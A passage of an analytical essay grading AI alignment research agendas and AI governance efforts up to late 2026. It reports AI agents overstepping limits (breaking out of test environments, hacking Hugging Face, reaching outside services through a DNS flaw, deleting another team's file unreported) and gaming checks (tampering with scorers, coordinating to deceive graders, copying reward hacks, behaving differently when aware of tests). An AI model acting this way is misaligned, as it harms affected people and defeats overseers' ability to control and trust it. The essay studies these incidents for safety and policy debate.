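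The comparison makes the newer work look better than it should, because Gao's team trained new models to be easy to interpret, whereas the 2022 researchers studied an existing one. Gao acknowledged this and guessed that the method would extend to existing models. He also reported that every current technique scores zero on the strictest tests devised so far. He took this as a reason to keep going, since the field has so much room to improve, but it also shows how far the field is from its goal.

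One commenter asked Gao what full understanding would mean, since a network contains more detail about the world than any person could hold in mind. If rough answers are enough, the commenter argued, ambitious interpretability starts to look like pragmatic interpretability. Another commenter defended the ambitious version, arguing that training a model to look good on an internal signal also teaches it to hide from that signal, while understanding the model might let developers fix the underlying cause.

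*Scalable End-to-End Interpretability* (2025) proposed a middle course, training an AI assistant to predict a model's behaviour from its activations. The assistant must express what it learns as a short list of concepts that people can read. If this works, the assistant will understand the model and people will get useful answers, but they will have to trust that the list leaves out nothing important.

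The field has not settled on either pragmatic or ambitious interpretability. The November survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) treats them as two of six research orientations, and lists how faithfully proxies track the real goal among the open problems.

### What the team has produced since December 2025

By June 2026 the team was calling itself the Language Model Interpretability team, without the word "mechanistic". *GDM Interp Progress Updates*, a list of its posts, shows five new ones that month, mostly about how Google's Gemini model behaves.

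Google DeepMind's *Models May Behave Worse When Eval Aware* complicates the lesson of the Sonnet 4.5 example. The researchers tested Gemini on three sets of scenarios that tempt a model to cheat, falsify data or blackmail someone. A second model read Gemini's reasoning and judged whether Gemini had noticed that the scenario was artificial. Gemini behaved unethically almost as often when it had noticed as when it had not. It behaved better than usual when it thought the scenario was a trap or a safety test, but worse when it thought it was a puzzle or a role-play.

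Gemini's results show that the rate of bad behaviour measured in such tests is not necessarily a minimum for the rate in ordinary use, as it would be if models only ever behaved better when they noticed a test. The researchers did not show that interpreting the test as a puzzle causes the bad behaviour, and Gemini might have behaved the same way without that interpretation.

In *SFT Drives Gemini's Safety Properties*, a Google DeepMind team investigated which stage of training gives Gemini its safety-related habits. The team took two versions of Gemini that had been pretrained to predict text and gave them only supervised fine-tuning, which is training on example answers. On a range of safety tests, these models unexpectedly scored much like the finished products, which had also gone through reinforcement learning. One commenter suggested that Google's reinforcement learning for safety might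 be weak, and the team did not claim that the result holds for other companies' models.

Google DeepMind's *Why Do Naive SFT Filters For Safety Properties Fail?* reports that removing bad example answers from a model's training data often does surprisingly little to prevent bad habits. It examines why for three of Gemini's habits, including blackmail in an artificial scenario. The team has also worked on probes intended for use on Gemini in production, in a paper cited by *Monitoring the Internal Monologue* (2026), and studied a model that produces text by a different process in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026).

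The change looks progressive so far by Lakatos's test. Within seven months the team had two findings that contradicted common or prior expectations, and it published a negative result that weakened the case for its own next step. But the two findings came from reading Gemini's written reasoning and retraining models, not from studying activations. They support the decision to work on practical problems but provide little evidence on whether looking inside networks helps solve them. The work on evaluation awareness also relied on Gemini's full written reasoning, which outsiders can't see and future models might not produce in readable form.

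### MIRI and ARC

MIRI's work on logical uncertainty was progressive, since logical induction was a new theorem that other people could check. Outsiders can't judge whether the private research MIRI began in 2017 was progressive, because they can't see it. Ngo (2026), in *What just happened? Pragmatism and Pessimization*, counts MIRI's secrecy as a sign of integrity, because MIRI withheld ideas that might have sped up AI. MIRI explained nothing away when it turned to policy in 2024, because it said openly that it no longer expected the technical work to succeed in time.

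ARC's matching sampling principle passes the test better than ARC's earlier goals did. It is a claim that could turn out to be false, and it led to a proof that an algorithm can beat sampling on wide random networks. This has not yet helped anyone find out what a trained model knows, so ARC has made progress on the narrower goal without showing that it will help achieve the original one.

### Whether "alignment research" changed its meaning

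Ngo's main charge in the same essay is much broader. He argues that researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did a great deal to advance AI capabilities, meaning what AI systems can do, while calling their work alignment. He thinks the distinction between alignment and capabilities research has therefore lost most of its meaning.

OpenAI researchers presented training on human ratings as groundwork for scalable oversight. OpenAI then used the method to make language models follow instructions. It also built WebGPT, a model that could search the web. The project attracted alignment researchers partly because a model that can look things up should be more honest. ChatGPT grew out of this work, and a team member described it to Ngo as "WebGPT minus the Web". ChatGPT's release in 2022 brought billions of dollars into AI.

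Ngo tells similar stories about the other two companies. Geoffrey Irving, who co-invented debate, moved from OpenAI to DeepMind and helped persuade it to build large language models. He then led work on Sparrow, a chatbot that its developers presented as an improvement in alignment. Demis Hassabis, DeepMind's chief executive, later said of training on human ratings, "You needed RLHF to build a real chatbot." Anthropic's first paper described building a general-purpose assistant as a way to tackle alignment directly.

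Some of this overlap follows from what alignment means, since a chatbot that does what its users intend is both better aligned and a better product than one that ignores them. The stronger evidence of drift is that the early work was supposed to lead to ways of supervising systems whose work people can't judge. Ngo writes that, to a first approximation, this next step never came, which is slightly too harsh because theorists have repaired parts of debate and Google DeepMind has trained a model with it. But no company reports releasing a model that depended on debate, while every major chatbot developer trains on human or AI ratings.

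Ngo also makes claims about motives, which are harder to check. He argues that people can justify almost any research by imagining a future in which it helps. He recalls Sam Altman saying in 2022 or 2023 that faster progress towards AGI would be safer, because it would leave less unused computing power for a sudden jump later. Ngo then learned that Altman planned to raise enormous sums for new chip factories, which would add computing power. He also criticises his own motives, saying he joined OpenAI largely for money and prestige. He does not claim to know that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Much of the essay relies on his memory of events he took part in, and he has already withdrawn one criticism after readers sent him evidence.

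The head of Anthropic's scalable oversight team replied that good science has to follow the evidence, even when a question seems to be about capabilities. He added that researchers need simple methods as a baseline, because without first studying training on human ratings, nobody could tell whether debate worked because of the arguments or the ratings. He thought the situation could have been much worse, since today's models mostly refrain from serious harm and write out reasoning that people can read. He accepted that the argument about unused computing power looked bad in hindsight, and said he would change his work if someone showed that earlier alignment research had made things worse.

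Ngo answered that nobody can reliably work out what would have happened otherwise, and that much of what went well was luck. This weakens his own case as well as the reply he was answering, because he can't measure how much harm the research did without that comparison. He can still show that the term "alignment research" now covers work with very different purposes.

Researchers should revise their goals in response to evidence, but they should announce the change. Nanda's team said what it had stopped doing and why, so critics could argue with the decision within days. The move from scalable oversight to better chatbots happened without any such statement. Ngo proposes that people write down the beliefs behind their decisions and say publicly when those beliefs prove wrong or they change their minds. This would produce most of the records needed to apply Lakatos's test.

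The next case is work on automating alignment research, which is already under way. Ngo predicts that this work will speed up AI development much more than its supporters expect. Anyone could check this later if the supporters say now how much acceleration they expect.

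## The record of AI governance by the same measure

Ngo wants people to write down what they expect and to admit when they were wrong. In AI governance, campaigners, legislators and companies have done the first of these, mostly since 2023. Six of their goals are specific enough to judge with the same five grades as the technical agendas.

### Why people expect governance to fail

The oldest argument, made by David Collingridge in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), is that people can easily change a technology while it is new, before anyone can foresee its harms, but struggle to change it once the harms are obvious. AI fits this pattern well. The European Commission proposed its AI Act in April 2021, 19 months before ChatGPT came out, and the draft contained almost nothing about general-purpose models. Legislators had to add rules for them halfway through negotiations.

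Pessimists also expect companies to water down any rules that do get written, because the companies employ most of the people who understand the systems. And they expect countries to race. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models a race in which each team can move faster by skimping on safety. Disaster becomes more likely when there are more teams, and when teams know how far along their rivals are. In September 2026, just after agreeing with the Chinese president, Xi Jinping, to share information about AI dangers, President Trump told journalists that the US would not be "putting on brakes" because it was ahead of China (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*).

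Some writers conclude that the effort belongs in technical work. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former member of OpenAI's Superalignment team, called the hope of an international safety treaty "fanciful" in *Situational Awareness* (2024). He wanted the US to build a lead and spend part of it on alignment. Christiano returned to ARC for a similar reason: he expects any delay to be short and chaotic and wants a method ready beforehand. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable" and thinks careful developers can make the risks very small. But he asks for new laws in the same essay, so he is pessimistic about a halt, not about governance as a whole. MIRI's leaders drew the opposite conclusion from their own technical record and turned to policy in 2024.

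### Binding duties in Europe

In June 2023 the European Parliament voted to require developers of all foundation models, which are large models that others build products on, to reduce their models' foreseeable risks. That November, France, Germany and Italy argued for codes of conduct instead. The final Act, in force since August 2024, puts the stricter duties on fewer developers. All developers of general-purpose models have to document them. Only developers of models with "systemic risk" also have to test for serious dangers, reduce them, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The Act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations.

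These duties began on 2 August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them on 2 August 2026, as the Act had laid down. According to Stan (2026), in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*, the Commission can evaluate models, restrict access to the market and fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. For a company with a turnover above €500 million, the maximum fine is therefore 3%, or about 11 days' revenue.

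The rest of the Act is behind schedule. An article in the Chinese business outlet Yicai, 高 (2026), *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, reports that rules for stand-alone high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, now start in December 2027, 16 months late. Rules for high-risk AI built into regulated products start in August 2028. By March 2026, seven months after the deadline, only eight member states had told the Commission their enforcement contact point.

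The EU's AI Office has begun enforcing the rules for general-purpose AI by sending developers formal requests for information. It sent the first on 24 August, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Its model evaluation unit had 36 staff when its enforcement powers took effect, according to Stan (2026), *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*. In July, OpenAI confirmed that two of its models had broken out of a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through Parliament, complained that the EU learned of this from a company blog post. The duty to report serious incidents had by then applied for almost a year, but nobody could yet fine a company for ignoring it.

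The European goal counts as met. Parliament wanted the duties to apply to every foundation model. It got them for the most capable ones, which are the models at issue here, and they took effect on the date set in the law. Four months of enforcement provide hardly any evidence on the separate question of whether 36 people can make companies behave differently.

### California, New York and Washington

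American advocates got less, although they had asked for more. In February 2024 the California state senator Scott Wiener introduced SB 1047, a bill that would have required developers of the largest models to hire outside auditors, hold back any model that posed an unreasonable risk of catastrophe, and be able to shut their models down. OpenAI and other companies lobbied against it, and Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it that September.

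A year after vetoing SB 1047, California Governor Gavin Newsom signed SB 53, which requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, report critical incidents to the state within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers. It sets no standard for how safe a model has to be. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation, about 26 minutes of revenue for a company that takes in $20 billion a year.

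New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025 with fines of up to $10 million for a first violation. Before signing it in December, Governor Kathy Hochul secured changes that brought it close to California's law and cut that maximum to $1 million. The act takes effect on 1 January 2027.

Both states moved from requiring companies to prevent harm to requiring them to disclose plans, so they met their goal in a restricted setting. Disclosure still has some force, because a company that breaks its published framework now breaks the law, which was not true when such frameworks were voluntary.

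The federal government has relied on voluntary arrangements. On 29 September 2026, OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, xAI and Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a one-page pact that Trump called "morally binding". According to *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026), the pact calls for four layers of controls and auditing, including outside evaluators and independent board oversight, and mentions future laws only vaguely. David Sacks, Trump's AI adviser, presented it as the companies accepting responsibility. Amodei signed it and called it "a start".

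He has since proposed five elements for a federal law: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, a limit on how fast AI systems can improve their successors, and pacing the most advanced development. The midterm elections improved the chances of such a law, because Democrats won both houses of Congress and take control in January. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged strong AI legislation much more likely but noted that it would still need Trump's signature. Overriding a veto takes two thirds of both houses. A law that Trump would sign may well resemble the accord.

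### Evaluators inside the companies

Outside evaluators used to mainly test finished models, shortly before release. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, argued that this was inadequate in *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026). A model can do damage inside the company long before release, and it may behave better in a test it recognises. Much of the risk also depends on the company's own monitoring and procedures. Apollo therefore asked for evaluators to work inside the companies with the same access as employees. Apollo stood to gain work from this, but the Hugging Face attack supports its case because the attack happened well before any final test.

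Amodei had already committed Anthropic to the idea in September, and Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised "employee-like access" on 12 September. Anthropic then gave this access to six staff members of METR, an evaluator. Under the terms in Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators*, the company can require narrow redactions but cannot veto a report.

The arrangement quickly led an outside evaluator to correct a company's account of its own risk, which is what advocates wanted evaluators to do. On 5 November METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as in 2024 and most of 2025, and it judged that the company's August risk report had understated the acceleration. However, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers speed up.

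OpenAI's version, announced on 16 November, is narrower. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six working inside OpenAI for four months to find out whether training encourages models to subvert their own or their successors' alignment, and whether anyone would notice the reasoning behind it. Apollo may explain publicly what it was not allowed to do. The nonprofit Transluce has six weeks to review OpenAI's tests for behaviour such as deception, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. METR and the interpretability company Goodfire are also taking part.

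Critics told NPR that this was far less than Altman had promised (*OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, 2026). Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety group Nightingale, said that only two of the four assessors seemed free to talk to employees and that none could read the company's internal messages. Tomek Korbak, one of three safety staff whom OpenAI had recently fired, called the September promise "an awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to walk back quietly. He has a grievance, but he had also been the technical contact for two outside evaluators who investigated the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for embedded evaluation and that it expects to deepen the relationships.

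In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) welcomed the programme, since nobody had forced OpenAI to do anything, but held that it still breaks the pledge. Both points seem right. The goal is met in a restricted setting. One company comes close to the original request and another meets it partly, both at their own discretion.

### Promises to stop at a danger threshold

In September 2023 Anthropic promised to pause scaling its models whenever its safety measures fell behind the models' abilities. At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies made a broader promise. Each would publish thresholds beyond which a model's risk would be intolerable, and would not develop or deploy a model at all if it could not keep the risk below them.

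Most of the large developers published such documents. Their commitments to pause have held up less well. In February 2026 *Time* reported that Anthropic had dropped its promise to pause regardless of what others did, because it thought pausing alone would achieve little while competitors continued. That promise counts as replaced. Anthropic at least announced the change, as Google DeepMind's interpretability team did with its own.

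OpenAI came closest to testing a threshold. On 18 August 2026, in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, it disclosed preliminary evidence that a coming model, Astra, might reach the "Critical" level for cyberattacks in its own safety framework. It paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks and strengthened its safeguards. By 11 September it had released GPT-6 Astra. The framework allows such a release if the safeguards are good enough, but OpenAI itself judged whether they were.

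OpenAI stopped training again in late September while reviewing incidents in which its agents had gone beyond their instructions on US government websites. It promised to resume only when it was confident of additional safeguards, and expected to have to pause again. The halt lasted 11 days. Radar Digital's *OpenAI resumes AI training with internet blocked* reports that experimental models had used a flaw in DNS, the internet's address system, to reach outside services, and that training resumed in offline environments. On 28 September the company also held back a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which had become more persistent in finishing its tasks. OpenAI's head of safety systems told the Associated Press that the model "didn't quite meet the bar" (Beaumont 2026, *OpenAI delays latest model over security concerns*).

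OpenAI's board has some power here too. Zico Kolter, who helped to prove the guarantee behind randomised smoothing and now chairs the board's safety committee, testified in court that the committee had twice formally asked to delay a model and met no pushback. Not For Private Gain (2026), a campaign that monitors OpenAI's restructuring, finds this encouraging but complains that nobody outside knows when or why the committee made these requests. On the day of the White House accord, the *New York Times* reported that OpenAI executives had dismissed internal safety warnings months before the models began hacking outside systems.

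Amodei disclosed on 30 November that Anthropic had put off pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve its alignment and the security of its weights. He attributed the delay to a higher standard that Anthropic had recently adopted, not to any incident (quoted in StanislavKrym 2026, *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*). Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to help improve later ones. Amodei wants the law to require 60 to 90 days, according to Parekh (2026, *AI*), who cites Reuters.

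The companies gave something up by pausing, and a pessimist in 2023 would probably not have predicted that they would. But the pauses fall short of the Seoul commitments. OpenAI stopped after things had gone wrong, and Anthropic applied a standard it had only just set. In neither case could an outsider have said beforehand what would trigger a stop or how long it would last. On a generous reading, the Seoul goal is met in a restricted setting.

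### Agreed limits and an international halt

The best-known call for a halt is the Future of Life Institute's open letter of March 2023. It asked every AI company to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the companies refused. No company stopped, and no government imposed a moratorium. In October 2025 the institute's *Statement on Superintelligence* went further and called for a ban on building superintelligence until there is broad scientific agreement that it can be done safely and strong public support for it.

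By the autumn of 2026 the heads of two leading companies were making weaker versions of the argument. Altman told staff in September that OpenAI might coordinate a voluntary pause with its rivals. Siddiqui (2026) noted in *OpenAI seizes on rogue AI fears, pinkie promises it's being responsible* that it might be hard to get them to agree. On 30 November Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. Companies would have to prove that their safeguards were adequate before each step past a limit, and the limits could rise as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman wrote that they would "rather never build superintelligence" than build it in a way that gives up human control.

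The proposed measure is perplexity, which shows how well a model predicts text. It is e raised to the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each fragment that came next. A model that always gave the right fragment a probability of 1/4 would have a perplexity of 4, as if choosing among four equally likely options. A lower score means better prediction. Perplexity has the advantage of being a single number that every company can compute, but Jared Kaplan of Anthropic, who published his own company's figures on 4 December, objected that it misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. Using it would also push companies towards more reinforcement learning, which can make a model much more useful without improving its text prediction.

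The bigger gap is in the rules. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, found that OpenAI's proposal has no first limit, nobody to check compliance and no penalty. The proposal therefore cannot be graded, just as a research agenda with the same omissions could not be.

Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, argues for going further. He writes for the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, and thinks making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. Amodei puts the American lead over Chinese models at rarely more than 6 to 12 months, so the six-week delay already uses up between 12% and 23% of it. A slowdown lasting years would need China's agreement. Lifland therefore wants the US to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that it is serious, and then negotiate.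 If the talks failed, the US would resume as slowly as it could without losing. He and Amodei disagree mainly about how long alignment will take. Amodei's plan could be enough if it takes a year or two, but Lifland doubts it will be that quick.

Governments have agreed on far less than a halt. After Trump's meeting with Xi, the White House announced a hotline with China for reporting AI incidents. A hotline could matter a great deal in a crisis, and people who want a treaty would probably want one too, but it doesn't limit anyone's AI development. Three and a half years after the letter, the grade for an international halt is "only by-products".

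### Rules adopted and risks reduced

| Goal | What was adopted by December 2026 | Grade |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duties in the EU (2023) | Duties for the most capable models, enforceable since August 2026 | Goal met |
| Binding duties in California and New York (2024–25) | Duties to publish plans and report incidents | Met in a restricted setting |
| Evaluators with employee-like access (2026) | METR at Anthropic, and narrower pilots at OpenAI | Met in a restricted setting |
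| A promise to pause regardless of competitors (Anthropic, 2023) | A policy without that promise | Goal replaced |
| Stopping at danger thresholds (Seoul, 2024) | Published thresholds, and pauses that companies chose for themselves | Met in a restricted setting |
| An international halt (2023) | A US–China hotline and promises to share information | Only by-products |

These grades measure what advocates got people to adopt. They don't show whether AI became less dangerous, and for most of the rules in the table nobody has tried to find out. Incident counts are a poor guide, because new duties and new evaluators reveal events that companies would once have kept quiet. A rise could mean worse behaviour, better reporting or more agents at work. A useful figure would be the number of unauthorised actions per thousand hours of agent work, measured the same way at several companies before and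 after a rule took effect, but no regulator publishes one.

Two changes probably did reduce particular risks. One was blocking internet access during training, which closes the route that OpenAI's models had used, at least until they find another. The other was stronger safeguards on a newer model, which took the UK AI Security Institute's experts hours instead of minutes to get past. Company engineers built those safeguards, but the public knows about the improvement because the UK government set up a body to test them.

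The changes in conduct are also hard to attribute to the laws. OpenAI attributed its autumn halt to incidents, and Amodei attributed his company's delay to the company's own standards. The Hugging Face attack happened while California's law was in force and the European duties applied. Legal pressure may still have made the companies more willing to stop. Altman and Amodei now say they want common rules, partly because a company that slows down alone loses ground to the others.

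## Does slow technical progress justify equal pessimism?

People who favour technical work on AI safety often point out how slowly governance moves. A critic can answer them with a parity argument:

1. The central technical agendas have not met their stated goals.
2. Pessimism about governance rests on the same kind of evidence.
3. Like evidence deserves like weight.
4. So slow governance is no reason to prefer technical work.

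*Let's think about slowing down AI* (Grace, 2022) makes a similar complaint. People who fear that an AI will seize control of the world can try to build a safer one first or try to stop anyone from building the dangerous one. Grace observes that people respond to enormous difficulties in alignment with enthusiasm for enormous efforts, but treat the difficulties of slowing AI down as a reason not to think about it.

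None of the five agendas has fully met its original goal so far, and campaigners have met one of their six governance goals. These grades fit the argument, but its first three steps all need defending.

### The training that the five agendas leave out

The five agendas omit the largest body of alignment work, which is training on human ratings and written principles. Arb Research found no manifesto for it, but some of the papers that started it did state goals.

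In 2017 Christiano and colleagues at OpenAI and DeepMind wanted to teach AI systems tasks for which people can recognise good behaviour but can't write a formula for it. A person watched pairs of short clips of a simulated robot and picked the better one. A second network learned to score the clips so that the chance of someone preferring clip A to clip B was

e^(r_A) / (e^(r_A) + e^(r_B))

where r_A and r_B are the two scores. A clip that scores 2 points more than another should therefore win about 88% of the time. The robot then learned, by reinforcement learning, to earn high scores. It mastered a backflip from about 900 comparisons, which took a person less than an hour. However, another simulated robot that was supposed to grasp an object learned to hold its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be grasping it. The diamond in ARC's vault is the same problem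 on a larger scale.

In 2022 OpenAI used this method to train GPT-3 to follow users' instructions. Raters preferred the trained model's answers over the original GPT-3's 85% of the time. On tasks where the prompt contained all the information needed, the trained model made things up about half as often.

Later that year Anthropic tried to train a harmless assistant without asking people to label harmful answers. Its method, constitutional AI, has a model criticise and rewrite its own answers using a short list of written principles, and train on the rewritten versions. The model then compares pairs of answers by the same principles, and those comparisons supply the rewards for further training. The resulting assistant was less harmful than comparable models trained on human ratings and gave fewer evasive replies.

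All three goals count as met, so they are an exception to the claim that technical work has not delivered. A defender of the parity argument can reply that the promises were modest. Nobody promised that the models would behave well on work that people can't judge, or when the models could tell that nobody was checking. Christiano, who helped invent the method, writes in *Returning to ARC* that modern AI systems "are not aligned with human intent".

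### How current models behave

In December 2026, the AI safety company Gray Swan published results from its *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, for which researchers gave 20 models ordinary tasks in 25 scenarios and counted how often each one cheated. According to *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026), cheating included tampering with the scoring program, reaching a goal in a way that defeated its purpose, and crossing a boundary. For example, an agent asked to free up space in shared storage deleted a 9,100 MB file that another team was using and did not report it.

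| Model | Share of runs with cheating |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra (OpenAI) | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 (Anthropic) | 4.1% each |
| Gemini 4 Neon (Google) | 8.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 (Anthropic) | 14.1% |
| Gemini 4 Hydrogen (Google) | 18.6% |
| Grok 4.7 (xAI) | 50.9% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash (Google) | 62.8% |

The best cheating rates are impressively low, but they add up over many tasks. If an agent does 100 independent tasks that each offer a similar opportunity to cheat, a 0.8% rate gives it a 55% chance of cheating at least once (1 − 0.992¹⁰⁰), and a 4.1% rate gives it a 98% chance. The estimates are also uncertain, with a range of 1.2% to 7.8% for Claude Opus 5.5.

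Gray Swan has a commercial interest too. It sells private evaluations to AI developers. Its co-founder Zico Kolter also chairs the safety committee of the board of OpenAI, whose models took the top places in the ranking. Gray Swan pays for the public tests itself under a written conflict-of-interest policy and publishes the results for each scenario's environment. These are sensible precautions, but a second group should repeat the test before anyone relies on the ranking.

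Other results are less reassuring. In *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) reported finding cheating in every one of its capability evaluations. For *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026), AISI tested an earlier version of Astra in simulated cybersecurity tasks with some of its safeguards switched off. The model attacked unauthorised targets, and did so more often than two older OpenAI models. OpenAI's newest model has the best score on Gray Swan's ordinary tasks, but only two months earlier AISI had found its predecessor worse than earlier models on a different test. A developer can't assume that good behaviour will carry over from one model to the next, or from one kind of work to another.

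Good behavior may not carry over from one agent to a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with more than 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone mostly cheated after seeing a teammate do it. When they saw that the cheat had been accepted, 94% copied it. When an AI reviewer had rejected it, 34% still cheated. Cheating also continued on a new problem with no record of anyone else's work, where 70% of agents that had earlier seen an accepted cheat did it again, compared with 32% of agents that had seen an empty record.

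Something similar happened outside the laboratory in July, before the attack on Hugging Face. By Faisal's account, about 1,200 OpenAI agents that should have been isolated exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to deceive a test's automatic scorer. A company can learn little from a single agent's low cheating rate about what a thousand agents will do together.

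One commenter on Christiano's post doubts that training of this kind is alignment work. The commenter thinks that models behave much as one would expect if developers had used reinforcement learning only to get useful work out of them, and that recent security incidents occurred at similar rates whatever each company had spent on alignment. Gray Swan's results count against the second claim, since the rates ranged from 0.8% to 62.8%. They don't settle the first, because a company could lower its rate by closing loopholes in its training tasks, which the commenter would call ordinary reinforcement learning.

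Timing is another reason to doubt the selection. *AI pause will likely backfire* argues that alignment research went badly before GPT-3 appeared in 2020 because researchers had nothing like a general intelligence to study. This could excuse much of MIRI's record, and perhaps the early work on debate. But ARC published its report on latent knowledge in 2021, Elhage and colleagues proposed listing every feature in 2022, and neither goal has fared better.

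The ambitious technical agendas, which promised safety in cases that people can't check, have therefore missed their goals, but alignment research as a whole has not.

### Lack of will and lack of ideas

The parity argument also assumes that research and governance disappoint for similar reasons. An objector can say that research stalls because the problems are hard, whereas governance stalls because people with power don't want it. *The current bottleneck is political will* takes this view of governance and proposes trying to influence the 100 to 1,000 people whose beliefs determine how much political will there is.

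If that is right, the past record of governance is a poor guide to its future, because political will, unlike a mathematical obstacle, can change in a week. *Why does LW not put much more focus on AI governance*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where much of the alignment debate takes place, says that people who dismiss governance are "badly calibrated". Its main evidence comes from ControlAI, a campaign group that sent unsolicited emails to members of both houses of the British Parliament. The emails led to 60 meetings, and 20 of the people the group met signed a statement taking the risk of extinction from AI seriously. AI safety researchers who heard about this were very surprised.

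One signature for every three meetings is a good return, but that rate excludes everyone who ignored the email. Twenty people are also a small share of a parliament with more than 1,400 members, and signing a statement is much easier for a politician than voting for a law that an industry opposes. The episode is better evidence that pessimists hadn't tried than that governance is easy.

Grace (2026), in *An easy coordination problem?*, asks why it is so hard for people to agree not to build more dangerous AI. She points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the arms race also say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk to humanity. Those four ought to be able to talk to each other, but each answers to investors, and none can make commitments for a Chinese company or the US government.

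The objection also separates will from difficulty too sharply. Some failures on the technical side were failures of will. OpenAI's Superalignment team struggled to get its promised computing power, and MIRI's researchers lost their institution when its strategy changed. On the governance side, better politicians would still need better measurements, because a legislator who wants to require a safe model has to define one. California's law requires companies to publish a plan but sets no standard of safety, and OpenAI's proposed limits rest on a measure that misses much of what makes a model capable.

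So the mix of causes differs, but the difference doesn't clearly favour research. Someone who thinks cheap AI labour can overcome the difficulty will expect research to speed up, and someone who thinks a serious accident would change politicians' minds will expect the same of governance. The record so far doesn't support either expectation.

### Copying a method and signing a treaty

Even if the evidence is similar, a long run of failures might matter less in technical research than in treaty-making, because a single research success would make up for it. Once one team finds a method that works, anyone can copy it, as other developers copied training on human ratings, whereas a treaty fails if one important country stays out.

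This is the best reason to treat the two records differently, but it applies only to methods that companies want to use. Training on human ratings spread quickly because it made chatbots better products. Adversarial training has existed since 2014 and makes networks harder to fool, but it also makes them less accurate on ordinary pictures, and a company that sells accuracy has little reason to accept that. Companies would also have little reason to adopt a method that made models safer but slower. If the danger comes from whichever company is least careful, such a method works only if every company adopts it.

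Suppose six companies lead the field and each has a 90% chance of voluntarily using a costly safety method. If their decisions are independent, the chance that all six use it is 0.9⁶, or about 53%. The same calculation applies to a voluntary agreement among the six. A law requiring the method could raise each company's chance, which is one way a research success may need governance before it does much good.

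Treaties don't always need everyone at the start, either. The Montreal Protocol, which restricts chemicals that damage the ozone layer, began in 1987 with a few dozen countries and now covers every member of the United Nations. Technical progress made agreement easier, because chemical companies were developing substitutes. Rules also spread within a country when one state copies another. New York's governor, for example, brought her state's law close to California's before she signed it.

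Research results can go out of date. A theorem stays true, but people may not build the systems it describes, as MIRI found. Nearly every defence that Carlini and his colleagues tested failed once attackers adapted to it. Laws also go out of date, and lawmakers had to extend the European Commission's first draft of the AI Act when general-purpose models arrived. Copying is a real advantage for cheap methods that also improve the product, but a small one for methods meant to hold in the worst case, which most of the five agendas were looking for.

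### What five failures can show

It is tempting to turn the record into a probability. Laplace's rule, from the eighteenth century, is the simplest way to do it. It treats every possible success rate p as equally likely before anyone has tried. Five failures in a row have probability (1 − p)⁵, so after seeing them, each p gets a weight in proportion to (1 − p)⁵. The chance that the next try succeeds is the weighted average of p:

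∫ p(1 − p)⁵ dp / ∫ (1 − p)⁵ dp = (1/42) / (1/6) = 1/7

After s successes in n tries, the rule gives a (s + 1)/(n + 2) chance of success on the next try. No successes in five tries gives about 14%. One success in six, which is the governance record, gives 2/8, or 25%.

These results don't show that governance is almost twice as promising. If exactly one of the 11 goals was going to succeed and all were equally likely, there was a 6 in 11 chance that it would be a governance goal. Even taken at face value, five failures leave a 1 in 20 chance that the true success rate is above 39%.

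The figure also depends on which tries one counts. Counting only the failure to elicit latent knowledge gives 1/3. If all of the roughly 70 agendas in Arb Research's catalogue had failed, the rule would give 1/72. If the three training goals that researchers met are added to the five agendas, there are three successes in eight tries, and the rule gives 40%. The rule assumes that the tries are alike, but a plan to follow written principles has little in common with a plan to list everything a network represents. It also assumes that each try is over, though people are still working towards the original aim of four of the five agendas, or one close to it. And it assumes an even chance of success before any evidence, which few people would give to a worst-case guarantee for a system smarter than its makers.

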